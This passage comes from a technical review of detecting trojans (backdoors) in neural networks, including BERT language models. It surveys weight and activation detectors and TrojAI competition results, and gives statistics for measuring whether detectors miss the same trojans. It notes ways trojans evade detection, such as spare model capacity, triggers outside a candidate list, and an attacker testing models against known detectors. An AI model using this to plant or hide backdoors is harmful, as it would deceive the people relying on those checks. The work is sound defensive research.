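where $x$ holds the model's 1,000 selected values and training sets the coefficients $w$ and $b$.

Subtracting the reference model would not help on its own, because it shifts every model by the same amount and so cannot change whether a flat boundary separates them. It helps when combined with step 3, because the division then puts the fine-tuning changes, rather than the much larger weights that all the models inherited, on a common scale.

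The method assumes that weight number 5,000 has the same role in every model, which is often false for models trained from scratch. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer with 512 units has 512! equivalent orderings, a number with more than a thousand digits, and training is equally likely to arrive at any of them. The unit that responds to the trigger may be the third in one model and the two-hundredth in another. Models fine-tuned from the same source mostly avoid this problem because they inherit its ordering.

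Huster and colleagues sort the values in each tensor so that weights can be compared across models however their units are arranged. For example, tensors with the weights 0.3, −0.1, 0.8 and 0.8, 0.3, −0.1 both become −0.1, 0.3, 0.8. After sorting, position 5,000 holds the 5,000th smallest weight in any tensor. The detector can no longer use information about where in the tensor each weight was.

Sorting helped greatly on models trained from scratch. On 400 small classifiers of clothing images, the sorted version needed only 20 training models to exceed an AUC of 0.95, while the unsorted version performed very poorly. Sorting was similarly important on most of the 2022 challenge models. On fine-tuned models, sorting destroys useful information. In Round 11, it lowered the AUC for ResNet models from 1.0 to 0.80. Models trained from scratch do not always need sorting, however. The unsorted version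 perfectly ranked the lava-world agents in Round 14, which also started from random weights.

### When weight detectors should miss trojans

Both classifier methods need labeled examples of similar models. Huster and colleagues found that theirs generally needs about 50 per architecture. In Round 9, which covered three language tasks and three architectures, each classifier had only about 23 examples, and many of the classifiers did poorly.

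A detector trained on too few models picks up many weights that separate poisoned from clean models only by chance, and its misses then have little to do with the trojans themselves. If a model has 100 million weights and none of them carries any information, roughly 150 would still perfectly separate 11 poisoned training models from 12 clean ones, because there are only about 1.35 million ways to divide 23 models into groups of those sizes. With 25 models in each group, almost certainly no weight would. In the April 2024 language model round, a classifier of this kind had no clean example to learn from.

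The training models also have to resemble the suspect model. Huster and colleagues trained the sorted detector on clothing classifiers with one trigger and tested it on models with a different trigger. Its AUC was between 0.83 and 1.0, so it had learned more than what one trigger looks like. But in Round 13, where the training and test models had different distributions and triggers, the method did little better than guessing, and only a detector that used a form of trigger inversion exceeded 0.8.

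A missing reference model matters less. In the three rounds of fine-tuned models where the linear method worked, leaving out the reference lowered the AUC by 0.02 to 0.07. A poisoned reference would be a worse problem, because if the attacker planted the trojan in the public model, subtracting that model would also subtract most of the trojan.

Model size may be the most important limit, because models keep growing. If a network needs all its capacity for its main task, it has little room for a trojan, so planting one should visibly disturb the weights. A network with far more parameters than its task requires can store the trojan as many tiny changes, each within the normal variation between training runs. Reese and colleagues report that, for a fixed dataset and type of trigger, the accuracy of ICSI's detector falls as models get larger.

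They caution against reading too much into the plot. Larger models yield more features, so the classifier needs more training examples to avoid overfitting, which may explain part of the decline. The models also differ in architecture, and a trojan may be easier to detect in a ResNet than in a VGG network, an older and simpler design, regardless of their sizes.

The Round 9 results are a partial check on the first of these problems. Huster and colleagues enlarged the training set with models that NIST released after the round, and the average AUC rose to 0.77. On question answering, the hardest of the three tasks, the detector still did better on two simpler architectures, Electra and DistilBERT, than on RoBERTa. This fits the idea that spare capacity hides trojans, but the comparison covers only three architectures on one task. Huster and colleagues propose that developers avoid giving models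 much more capacity than they need, which would make tampering easier to notice, but they did not test this.

Ordinary training choices shift weights too. Reese and colleagues point out that pruning, which deletes weights, and quantization, which rounds them to save memory, can imitate or hide a trojan's traces. The more clean models vary, the higher a defender has to set the cut-off to avoid false alarms, and the more trojans fall below it. Unbalanced training data did not explain what Fields and colleagues' test detected. They had worried that it might, since poisoning adds images to the target class, but the target row stood out whether the target was a traffic sign with 210 training images or one with 2,250.

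### Attention that drifts to the trigger

Activation detectors can find a trojan whose effect on the weights is too small to notice. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) examines the attention heads of BERT models that label reviews as positive or negative. For each token in a sentence, a head assigns attention weights that add up to 1 across all the tokens and determine how much information it takes from each. In some heads, most tokens give their largest attention weight to the same token, such as "brilliant" in a film review. When the researchers inserted the trigger word "entirely" into a poisoned model's input, the tokens in such a head gave their largest weight to "entirely" instead. Lyu and colleagues call this attention focus drifting.

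With the true triggers inserted, drift was common in poisoned models and rare in clean ones. It was clearest in heads that normally focus on separators such as commas. Across four sets of reviews, 80 to 93% of the poisoned models had at least one such head that drifted, compared with 0 to 1% of the clean models. The other 7 to 20% of poisoned models showed no drift in these heads even with the trigger present, though some may have shown it in other heads.

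Lyu and colleagues also disabled the drifting heads to see whether the trojan stopped working. Accuracy on triggered reviews rose by 22 to 32 percentage points, but it had started close to zero, so about two thirds or more of those reviews still got the wrong label. They conclude that drift is the main cause of the misbehaviour, and *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeats the claim, but the results show only that the drifting heads account for part of it.

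A defender does not have the trigger, so AttenTD, the detector that Lyu and colleagues built, first searches for candidates. It inserts each of 5,486 neutral words into a set of clean reviews and keeps those that flip at least 90% of the labels. It also combines the five most promising words into phrases, in case the trigger has several words. It then inserts each candidate again and classifies the model as poisoned if any of them makes the attention heads' focus drift.

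AttenTD had an AUC of 0.94 to 0.97 on the four sets of reviews, while Neural Cleanse, which was designed for images, stayed close to 0.5. AttenTD combines an attention check with a search suited to text, so the comparison does not show how much the attention check contributed. The search also had an advantage a real defender would lack, because Lyu and colleagues chose their word and phrase triggers from a set of neutral words that appears to come from the same lexicon as the 5,486 candidates. A name like "James Bond" would probably not be on such a list. If nothing on the list set off the trojan, the model's attention would look normal and AttenTD would miss it.

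### Loops in neuron activity

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, looked for neurons that become active together. They ran many images through a network, recorded each neuron's activations, and calculated the correlation $\rho$ between every pair. The distance between two neurons is $1-\rho$, so neurons whose activations rise and fall together are close, whichever layers they are in. They connected all pairs closer than a threshold and gradually raised the threshold. As it rose, loops of connected neurons appeared, then disappeared when connections across the middle filled them in.

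Four neurons arranged in a ring might have a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours and 0.3 between opposite neurons. The four neighbouring pairs connect when the threshold reaches 0.4, which forms a loop. The opposite pairs connect at 0.7, which fills the loop in. The loop's persistence is the difference between the two thresholds, 0.3.

Zheng and colleagues compared 70 clean and 70 poisoned classifiers of handwritten digits. The most persistent loop lasted significantly longer in the poisoned ones, and it often contained a strong link between a neuron near the input and one near the output. They interpret this link as a shortcut in which an early neuron responds to the trigger and a late neuron that depends on it changes the label. They got this result with triggered images in the data.

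Zheng and colleagues' detector has only a few clean images per model, so it makes more by changing them one pixel or small patch at a time. It turns the resulting loops into 12 features for a classifier, which also has to learn from labeled models. The AUC was 0.89 to 0.97 on models they trained themselves. On TrojAI's Round 1 it was 0.87 for ResNets and 0.69 for DenseNets, another architecture. Small changes to an image can partly imitate that round's polygon triggers but are much less like a filter over the whole image, so the detector would probably miss more filter trojans.

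### Dependence on the trigger search

Like AttenTD, an activation detector that Reese and colleagues describe needs triggered inputs. It reads language models' final-layer outputs on those inputs. Weight analysis also needs triggered inputs when it uses gradients instead of the weights themselves. Probes on language models similarly depend on the prompts the defender chooses.

Many of an activation detector's misses therefore depend on where its inputs come from. If they come from a trigger search, both methods will probably miss any trojan that the search fails to activate, however sensitive the internal measurement is. The activation detector can still correct the search's other errors, such as by confirming a trojan whose recovered trigger flips too few labels to be convincing, or by clearing a clean model in which the search found a natural patch. A weight detector doesn't use inputs,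 so its misses aren't tied to the search in this way, although both could still miss a trojan confined to one source class.

Some trojans also change how a model responds to ordinary inputs. Acharya, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning*, used this to detect poisoned game-playing agents without needing the trigger. An agent scores its possible actions and estimates how good its current situation is. The detector computes the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that shows how much each of these outputs would change if each part of the agent's view changed slightly. In an example from Reese and colleagues, seeing lava lowered a clean agent's scores for certain actions but did not lower a poisoned agent's, even with no trigger in view. A classifier trained on the Jacobians of labeled agents had an AUC of 0.99 in the lava round and, without retuning,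 0.98 in a later round with new environments.

This method would miss a trojan that did not change the agent's ordinary aversion to lava. It also depends on which clean situations the defender samples, and reaching 0.99 required sampling over long episodes. Reese and colleagues suggest using trigger inversion to find situations in which the agent is already close to failing, which would make the detector partly dependent on search again.

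## How to measure whether two detectors miss the same trojans

Given how the detectors work, both families might miss some of the same trojans, such as those confined to one source class. Checking this requires counting the trojans each detector misses on the same poisoned models and comparing the overlap with what chance would produce, since even two detectors with nothing in common will miss some of the same trojans.

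### Counting joint misses

Chance overlap is the share of poisoned models that both detectors would miss if their misses were conditionally independent. This means that, among poisoned models, a miss by one detector doesn't change the probability that the other misses the same model. If detector A misses a share $m_A$ of the poisoned models and detector B misses a share $m_B$, the chance overlap is $m_A \times m_B$. The measurement has four steps.

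1. Run both detectors on the same poisoned and clean models and keep every score.
2. Choose a cut-off for each detector so that both have the same false alarm rate, such as 10% of the clean models.
3. Sort the poisoned models into a two-by-two table according to which detectors caught them.
4. Compare the number of joint misses, the models that both detectors judged clean, with the number that independence predicts.

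The false alarm rates have to match because a detector that flags more models also misses fewer. An exact match is not always possible. Reese and colleagues found that some detectors in TrojAI's Round 3 only returned a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, which leaves one usable cut-off, so the other detector's cut-off has to move to match. The match is also less precise in small rounds. If a detector flags 5 of 50 clean models, its true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%.

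Suppose, hypothetically, that detector A misses 20 of 100 poisoned models, detector B misses 25, and 12 of those models are missed by both. If their misses were independent, we would expect only 0.20 × 0.25 × 100 = 5 joint misses.

| | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches | 67 | 13 | 80 |
| A misses | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

A defender who rejects every model that either detector flags would still accept 12% of the poisoned models. A alone misses 20%, and the two detectors together would miss only 5% if their misses were independent. The combined rate is higher than 5% because B catches 75% of all poisoned models but only 40% of those that A misses. Using both detectors also adds false alarms, since B flags some clean models that A does not.

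The two miss rates alone don't determine the overlap. With 20 and 25 misses, the number of joint misses could be anything from 0 to 20. Similar AUCs are even less informative because they don't determine the miss rates. Scores that rise and fall together from round to round show that some rounds are harder for both detectors, but within each round the detectors could still miss entirely different models.

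### Odds ratio, phi, Q and kappa

Several statistics measure how strongly two detectors' misses are associated. In the formulas below, $a$ is the number of models that both detectors catch (67 in the example), $b$ the number that only B misses (13), $c$ the number that only A misses (8) and $d$ the number that both miss (12).

The odds ratio compares B's odds of missing a model that A missed with its odds of missing one that A caught. In the example, these are 12 to 8 and 13 to 67:

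$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{ad}{bc} = \frac{67\times 12}{13\times 8} = 7.7$$

A value of 1 means independence. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no outcomes, and it is 0 under independence:

$$\phi = \frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}} = \frac{700}{1732} = 0.40$$

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten ways of measuring how much classifiers' errors differ. They recommended the Q statistic, mainly because it is easy to calculate and interpret. It rescales the odds ratio to run from −1 to 1, with 0 for independence:

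$$Q = \frac{ad-bc}{ad+bc} = \frac{700}{908} = 0.77$$

Kappa measures how much more often the detectors agree than chance would lead them to. In the example they agree on 79% of the poisoned models, and independent detectors with the same miss rates would agree on 65%:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.79-0.65}{1-0.65} = 0.40$$

Kuncheva and Whitaker give a slightly different formula for a pair of classifiers, which yields 0.403.

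In a second invented example, A misses only 5 of the 100 models and B misses 25, including all 5 that A misses. B adds nothing to A, because it catches none of A's misses. Yet phi is 0.40, the same as in the first example, where B caught 8 of A's 20 misses. Kappa falls to 0.27 because the difference in miss rates counts as disagreement. Q rises to its maximum of 1, as it does whenever all of one detector's misses lie within the other's, so it doesn't reflect the 20 trojans that A catches and B misses.

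Phi also cannot reach 1 unless the two miss rates are equal. With 20 and 25 misses, its highest possible value is 0.87. Kappa gives joint catches the same weight as joint misses, so two detectors that rarely miss will agree on most models whether or not their misses overlap. After the correction for chance, kappa depends on only a few models.

A defender most needs to know the share of trojans that would get past both detectors, and none of these statistics gives it. Kuncheva and Whitaker tested whether measures like these predict how much a team of classifiers improves on its best member. They built 14,700 teams of three classifiers from medical data on breast tumours and combined each team's outputs in several ways. No measure's correlation with the improvement was above 0.47, and for Q the correlation was −0.17 under majority voting. They concluded that the measures had no useful predictive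 value in this experiment.

The double fault, one of the ten measures, is the share of cases that both classifiers get wrong. On poisoned models it is the joint miss rate. Shipp and Kuncheva found that it was one of only two measures that tracked the accuracy of some ways of combining classifiers, which did not surprise them because double faults are indirectly connected to that accuracy. The joint miss rate is therefore the figure to report first. The odds ratio or phi can then help show whether the overlap is larger than expected by chance.

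### How few misses a round supplies

Even 100 poisoned models give an imprecise answer. In the first example, the 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate runs from 7% to 20%. For the odds ratio, a standard approximation works on its logarithm:

$$\ln(7.7) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{67}+\tfrac{1}{13}+\tfrac{1}{8}+\tfrac{1}{12}}$$

The interval is 2.6 to 23 when converted back. The detectors clearly miss the same models more often than chance predicts, but the link could be moderate or very strong.

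Many TrojAI rounds were smaller. The test set of malicious-PDF detectors had about 60 poisoned models, and a February 2024 round on network traffic had about 24. The table matches the example's miss rates as closely as whole numbers allow.

| Poisoned models | A misses | B misses | Joint misses predicted | Joint misses found | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 25 | 5 | 12 | 7.7 | 2.6 to 23 |
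| 60 | 12 | 15 | 3 | 7 | 7.0 | 1.8 to 28 |
| 24 | 5 | 6 | 1.25 | 3 | 8.0 | 0.9 to 70 |

With 24 poisoned models, the interval includes 1, so the same degree of overlap is compatible with the two detectors missing trojans independently. The approximation is also crude for counts this small.

Overlap is harder to measure for better detectors because they miss fewer trojans. Round 10 had 72 poisoned test models. If two detectors each missed four of them, independence would predict 0.22 joint misses. A single joint miss would be more than four times that prediction, yet independent detectors would have at least one about 21% of the time. Two joint misses would be much stronger evidence of dependence, since they would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued more generally that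 when failures of safety-critical software must be extremely rare, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

### Correlations across clean and poisoned models

Adding the clean models to the table would supply more data, but the table would no longer measure whether the detectors miss the same trojans. Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flag 10% of clean ones, with errors that are independent within each group. The expected counts for 100 poisoned and 100 clean models are as follows.

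| | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Both judge clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Clean | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| Together | 82 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

Phi is 0 in each row, but it is (82² − 18²) / 100², or 0.64, for the two rows together. The detectors' combined outputs are strongly correlated only because both detectors usually give the right answer. Out of 100 trojans, they have one miss in common, which is the number independence predicts.

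The correlation grows as the detectors improve. If each detector flagged 99% of poisoned models and 1% of clean ones, the correlation would be 0.96. Two perfect detectors would have a correlation of 1, even though neither misses a trojan. A high correlation over a whole test set may therefore only mean that both detectors are accurate. The correlations that Reese and colleagues published for TrojAI's detectors have this problem, because they cover clean and poisoned models together.

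Kuncheva and Whitaker avoid part of the problem by recording whether each classifier was right or wrong instead of what it answered. In the example above, that would bring the correlation down to 0, but only because the miss rate and the false alarm rate are equal. If two independent detectors each missed 40% of the poisoned models and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones, their errors would have a correlation of 0.12 over a balanced set, since both make most of their errors on poisoned models. Measuring the correlation separately for poisoned and clean models removes this effect whatever the error rates are.

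### Easy and hard trojans

The same distortion can arise among the poisoned models themselves. Suppose half the trojans are easy and half are hard, and each detector misses 5% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones, independently within each type. With 200 models of each type, we would expect both detectors to miss 200 × 0.05² = 0.5 of the easy trojans and 200 × 0.45² = 40.5 of the hard ones, a total of 41 out of 400 (10.25%). Each detector misses 25% overall, so anyone who ignored the types would expect 25 joint misses (6.25%). The 16 extra joint misses would look like a link between the detectors, with an odds ratio of 2.8 and a phi of 0.21.

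Wang, Mei and colleagues report real counts of this sort in their comparison of image detectors. K-Arm missed 49 of the 80 poisoned models and ABS missed 35, so if their misses were independent, both would miss about 21 of the same models. If the misses were independent within each of the four trigger types, that number would be about 27. From the counts for each type, the overlap must be at least 22, so the two methods missed more of the same models than the overall rates predict. The counts do not show whether their misses were also linked within each type.

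To separate the two effects, an analyst can calculate the expected number of joint misses within each type and add up the results. If the total matches the observed number, differences in difficulty are enough to explain the overlap. An analyst who pools several rounds to get more misses needs the same calculation, because rounds also differ in difficulty.

This adjustment changes the explanation of the overlap, but a defender who faces the same mixture of trojans will still accept 10.25% of them. The adjustment can also hide a weakness that the detectors share. If both miss filter triggers because neither can represent a change to the whole image, that shared limitation makes filters a "hard type".

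The joint miss rate can also be lower when the detectors struggle with different types of trojan. If A misses 5% of patches and 45% of filters, and B misses 45% of patches and 5% of filters, they jointly miss only 2.25%, far below the 6.25% expected from their overall miss rates if their misses were independent. A defender would hope to see this pattern in detectors from different families.

Building two detectors separately does not guarantee that their misses are independent, as an experiment with ordinary software showed. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the idea that programs written independently to the same specification rarely fail on the same input. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decided whether radar data called for launching an interceptor missile. In 1984 the researchers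 ran all of them on one million randomly generated cases.

Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 cases on which more than one failed, but there were 1,255. One program written in Virginia failed on 323 cases, and one written in California failed on all of those and 613 others. For that pair, Q is 1 and phi is 0.59.

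Knight and Leveson traced some of these shared failures to similar mistakes. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, but the two comparisons can give different results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be inherently harder and lead different programmers to make the same mistakes. They also noted that they had tested only one application, and that redundancy could still help, even if it helped less than it would if the versions failed independently.

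A difference in method is a better reason to expect two trojan detectors to miss different trojans than a difference in authorship. *Relationships Between Accuracy and Diversity in Heterogeneous Ensemble Classifiers* (Gilpin and Dunlavy, 2009) found that combinations of different kinds of classifier could be both more accurate and more diverse than the classifiers they started from. But two methods can still have trouble with the same trojans, so the analyst needs to know what makes a trojan hard to detect.

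In Round 11 of TrojAI, according to Reese and colleagues, the better detectors' accuracy was more than 20% lower on poisoned models without filter triggers. It also averaged 76% on models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% on those with more. In Round 4, one team's detectors were more sensitive to low numbers of classes and another team's to high numbers, which Reese and colleagues attribute to the teams' different approaches. The teams may therefore have made errors on different models, but Reese and colleagues measured how much accuracy shifted, not which trojans each detector missed.

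Dividing the models by type also leaves few misses in each group. Round 11 had 108 poisoned test models. A detector that missed 10% of them would have about 11 misses, or an average of fewer than three per type if the models were divided equally among four types.

### Contest trojans and an attacker's trojans

An overlap measured on contest models applies to the mixture of trojans that the organisers planted. Reese and colleagues estimate that the settings NIST could vary in Round 4 allowed about 900 million models, and their analysis covered about 300 of them. Different settings could change the proportions of easy and hard trojans, and therefore the joint miss rate, even if neither detector changed.

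Researchers working on TrojAI also ran detectors on some of the models that NIST had discarded because their triggers were too unreliable. In the August 2023 question answering round, the median fall in AUC was less than 0.05. In the April 2024 language model round, four detectors had an AUC of 1.0 on the official test models, but their scores varied widely on 12 excluded models with weaker trojans, where the worst did no better than guessing. With a suitable cut-off, these four detectors would have missed no trojans in the official models, leaving no overlap to measure.

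Attackers can also choose which trojans to release after testing them, which the contest did not allow for. In the first example, 12% of the poisoned models get past both detectors. An attacker with copies of both could train ten poisoned models, test them all and release one that passes. If each model has a 12% chance of passing, the chance that at least one does is 72%. With independent detectors and a 5% joint miss rate, it would be 40%. The attacker could improve the odds further by training the models to evade both detectors. A joint miss rate measured on contest models therefore probably understates the risk from an attacker who knows which detectors the defender uses.

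## What happened when TrojAI detectors were combined

TrojAI's testers had every submitted detector's output for every test model. They published few of these outputs but used them to build ensembles, which combine the outputs of several detectors. At a fixed false alarm rate, an ensemble can catch more trojans than its best member only if other members are right about some of the models that the best one gets wrong. The ensemble experiments that Reese and colleagues describe are therefore the closest TrojAI comes to a direct test of whether its detectors miss different trojans. However, these experiments all used cross-entropy loss to measure success, so a better score may mean fewer misses, better calibration or both.

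### Stacking the submissions of Rounds 1 to 9

The largest experiment used stacking, which means training one model on the outputs of others. The testers counted every submission in Rounds 1 to 9 as a separate detector, even when one team had sent in several versions, and kept those with a loss below 0.44 on the test models. This left 5 to 20 detectors per round. Using the detectors' recorded probabilities and the test models' labels, they then trained a second model to combine those probabilities into one.

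They tried two second-stage models. LASSO is a linear regression that gives each detector a weight and adds up the weighted probabilities. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that detector $j$ gave to model $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a poisoned model and 0 for a clean one, LASSO chooses the weights $\beta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_j \beta_j\,p_{ij}\Big)^2+\alpha\sum_j|\beta_j|$$

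The first term is the prediction error over $n$ models. The second is a penalty on the weights, which the testers scaled with $\alpha = 0.005$. The penalty pushes the weight of a detector that adds little to exactly zero, so LASSO tends to drop detectors that nearly duplicate others. The alternative was a support vector machine, a more complex method that kept every detector. To limit overfitting, the testers first compressed the detectors' outputs into fewer numbers with principal component analysis.

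The table gives losses on the holdout models, which were not used to fit the ensembles. The last column is the average correlation between the outputs of two detectors on those models.

| Round | Task | Detectors | Best single detector | LASSO | Support vector machine | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Traffic signs | 5 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.258 | 0.78 |
| 2 | Traffic signs | 12 | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 | 0.86 |
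| 3 | Traffic signs | 17 | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 | 0.71 |
| 4 | Traffic signs | 10 | 0.318 | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.76 |
| 5 | Sentiment | 20 | 0.241 | 0.152 | 0.179 | 0.79 |
| 6 | Sentiment | 7 | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.68 |
| 7 | Named entities | 14 | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.188 | 0.84 |
| 8 | Question answering | 7 | 0.399 | 0.483 | 0.701 | 0.73 |
| 9 | Three language tasks | 13 | 0.391 | 0.487 | 0.605 | 0.84 |

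An ensemble beat the best single detector in Rounds 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7, though only by 0.004 in Round 1. The LASSO ensemble won clearly in Round 3, with a loss of 0.171 against 0.293 for the best single detector. Both ensembles did worse than the best single detector in Rounds 2, 6, 8 and 9. In Round 8 the support vector machine's loss was 0.701, slightly worse than the 0.693 of a detector that outputs 0.5 for every model.

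The comparison is a little unfair to the ensembles, because nobody could know in advance which single detector would do best on the holdout models. A defender would have had to choose by test score. In Round 1, the detector chosen this way had a holdout loss of 0.281, and both ensembles beat it by a wider margin than they beat the best holdout detector. The ensembles' four defeats would still not become wins if the single detector were chosen by test score.

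On the test models, an ensemble beat the best single detector in all nine rounds, but the testers had fitted the ensembles to those models. Between the test and holdout sets, loss changed on average by 14% for the best single detector, 51% for LASSO, and 60% for the support vector machine.

Some of LASSO's holdout losses may be higher because it outputs a weighted sum of probabilities, which can fall below 0 or rise above 1, where the loss is undefined. The testers had moved the detectors' own out-of-range outputs to within $10^{-12}$ of 0 or 1. If they did the same to the ensemble's outputs, one confident error would add 27.6 to the summed loss and raise the average over Round 2's 144 test models by 0.19. A few such errors could explain most of LASSO's loss of 0.716 in Round 2.

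### Correlated outputs

Reese and colleagues use Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, to explain why ensembles should work. If each juror independently has a better than even chance of being right, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. For example, a majority vote of three independent detectors, each right 80% of the time, is right about 90% of the time. The gain depends on independence, and the 17 submissions are not all independent because they came from only three teams.

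To measure agreement between detectors, the testers correlated the outputs of every pair. The mean correlation ranged from 0.68 to 0.87 across the test and holdout sets of the nine rounds. Reese and colleagues concluded that the detectors probably made similar errors, which the ensembles amplified instead of cancelling, and that this added to the overfitting.

The evidence for overfitting is good, but the correlations say much less about shared errors than they seem to, because they pool clean and poisoned models. Suppose two detectors answer only 0.1 or 0.9 and are right about 90% of each group, which gives each a loss of 0.325, close to that of the best real detectors. If $\varphi$ is the correlation between their errors within each group, the correlation over all the models is

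$$r = 0.64 + 0.36\,\varphi$$

A value of 0.68 then corresponds to a $\varphi$ of 0.11, and 0.87 to a $\varphi$ of 0.64. The published range is therefore compatible with both almost independent errors and strongly shared ones. Real detectors differ in accuracy, so the baseline value of 0.64 is only a guide.

Near-copies also raise the averages. Both detectors came from the same team in 49 of the 136 pairs formed by Round 3's 17 detectors, and in 9 of Round 6's 21 pairs. Every round had at least one pair with a correlation above 0.95, and in Round 5 the highest was 1.000. The least correlated pair on Round 6's holdout models had a correlation of 0.47, which is about what two detectors that only just met the entry limit of 0.44 would have if their errors were independent.

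Over the nine rounds, the ensembles' gain had almost no relationship with the mean correlation. If shared errors had decided the results, the ensembles should have done worst in the rounds with the highest correlations. Instead, they lost in Round 6, which had the lowest mean correlation. In Round 7, which had one of the highest, the support vector machine cut the loss from 0.322 to 0.188.

Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, one of the program's testing teams, removed the near-copies by using only each team's best submission. It combined them with bagged trees, which are many decision trees that each learn from a different random sample of the models and then vote. The laboratory fitted the trees to four fifths of a round's test models, scored them on the remaining fifth, and rotated until it had scored every model. The ensemble had a lower loss than the best single detector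 in every round from 0 to 10 except Round 2. It won in three of the four rounds where stacking lost:

| Round | Best single detector | Bagged trees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.324 | 0.334 |
| 6 | 0.256 | 0.146 |
| 8 | 0.307 | 0.191 |
| 9 | 0.303 | 0.256 |

These scores are from test models, and single detectors could do much worse on the holdout set. In Round 8, the detector with the best test loss, 0.307, had a loss of 0.436 on the holdout models. The bagged trees' results therefore do not show that the ensemble would have won on the holdout set.

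### Random forests in Rounds 3 and 6

The testers ran a more careful experiment on Rounds 3 and 6, using the same detectors as in the stacking experiment, grouped by team. Round 3 had five detectors from Team A, nine from Team B and three from Team C. Round 6 had four from Team B and three from Team C. Some of Team A's detectors output only probabilities of 0.1 or 0.9, Team B's used between 5 and 12 different values, and most of Team C's gave every model a different probability.

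Decision trees can handle this mixture because they only compare each output with a cut-off. Reese and colleagues show a small tree for Round 3 that first checks one of Team A's detectors. If that detector outputs 0.1, the tree checks a detector from Team C and classifies the model as clean if the second output is 0.67 or less. Of the 288 test models, 136 met both conditions, and 130 of those were clean.

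The other six were poisoned, so at these cut-offs the two detectors jointly missed 6 of the round's 144 trojans, or 4%. Such counts are rarely published. Team C's detector must have caught at least half of the trojans that Team A's missed. No detector in the experiment had a loss below 0.299 on these models, so Team A's, which answered only 0.1 or 0.9, must have made at least 26 errors. At most 14 of those were false alarms, because 130 of the 144 clean models met both conditions. Team A's detector therefore missed at least 12 trojans, and Team C's missed only 6 of them.

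The count overstates how well the two detectors work together, because the tree's detectors and cut-off were selected to fit these same models. It also does not show whether the overlap was larger than chance would produce, because that depends on how many trojans Team C's detector missed overall.

The testers first built random forests, which averaged 1,024 such trees. Each tree was fitted to a random sample of the test models and could use only a random selection of detectors at each split. This reduces the overfitting of single trees, which often did much worse on the holdout models.

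The testers also wanted a smaller ensemble that would take less time to run. They grouped similar detectors and took the one with the lowest loss from each group. To measure similarity they used Kendall's rank correlation, which checks, for every pair of AI models, whether two detectors rank the pair the same way:

$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_1)(C+D+T_2)}}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs that both detectors rank in the same order, and $D$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $T_1$ is the number of pairs that only the first detector ties, and $T_2$ is the number that only the second ties. The distance between two detectors is $1-\tau_b$. For example, a detector that scores four models 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4 has distance 0 from one that scores them 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.7, because both rank the models the same way.

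This distance also pools clean and poisoned models. In Round 3, the testers found that it made Team A's detectors, which had two or three possible answers, look too similar to one another and Team C's look too different. The first selection of seven contained three detectors from Team C and only one from Team A.

To find out which detectors mattered, the testers shuffled one detector's outputs at a time and measured how much the forest's accuracy fell. With all 17 detectors in the forest, shuffling any one of them made little difference, probably because a near-copy from the same team could take its place. The testers then took the selection of seven, removed the detectors that contributed least, and added one more from Team A. This left an ensemble of five, with members from all three teams. The table shows the losses on the holdout models. The best single detectors are those from the stacking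 experiment.

| Detectors used | Round 3 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 0.293 | 0.296 |
| Forest of Team A's detectors | 0.295 | none eligible |
| Forest of Team B's detectors | 0.233 | 0.280 |
| Forest of Team C's detectors | 0.380 | 0.329 |
| Forest of a small selection from all teams | 0.149 | 0.218 |
| Forest of all detectors | 0.148 | 0.203 |

In Round 6, LASSO and the support vector machine had losses of 0.343 and 0.337 with the same seven detectors. The detectors made the same errors in both experiments, so stacking lost that round because of how it combined the detectors, not because they shared errors.

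### What the single-team forests control for

A forest can improve on a single detector without other teams' detectors, by recalibrating its probabilities or combining several versions of it. Forests built from one team's detectors show how much of the gain comes from this. In Round 3, a forest of Team B's detectors lowered the loss from 0.293 to 0.233, and adding the other teams' detectors lowered it to 0.148, so about 40% of the total improvement needed only one team. In Round 6, the share was about 17%.

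The rest of the improvement may not come entirely from catching more trojans. Team B's detectors in Round 3 used at most 11 different values, so a forest built on them alone could vary its confidence only in coarse steps. Team C's continuous scores allow finer ones. Raising the probability on a correct answer from 0.90 to 0.97 lowers its contribution to the loss by 0.075. If that happened on most models, and the wrong answers did not become more confident, it would account for nearly all of the 0.085 gained from the other teams without changing any verdicts. Comparing AUC, or misses at a matched false alarm rate, would separate this effect from better detection, but the holdout results are all cross-entropy losses.

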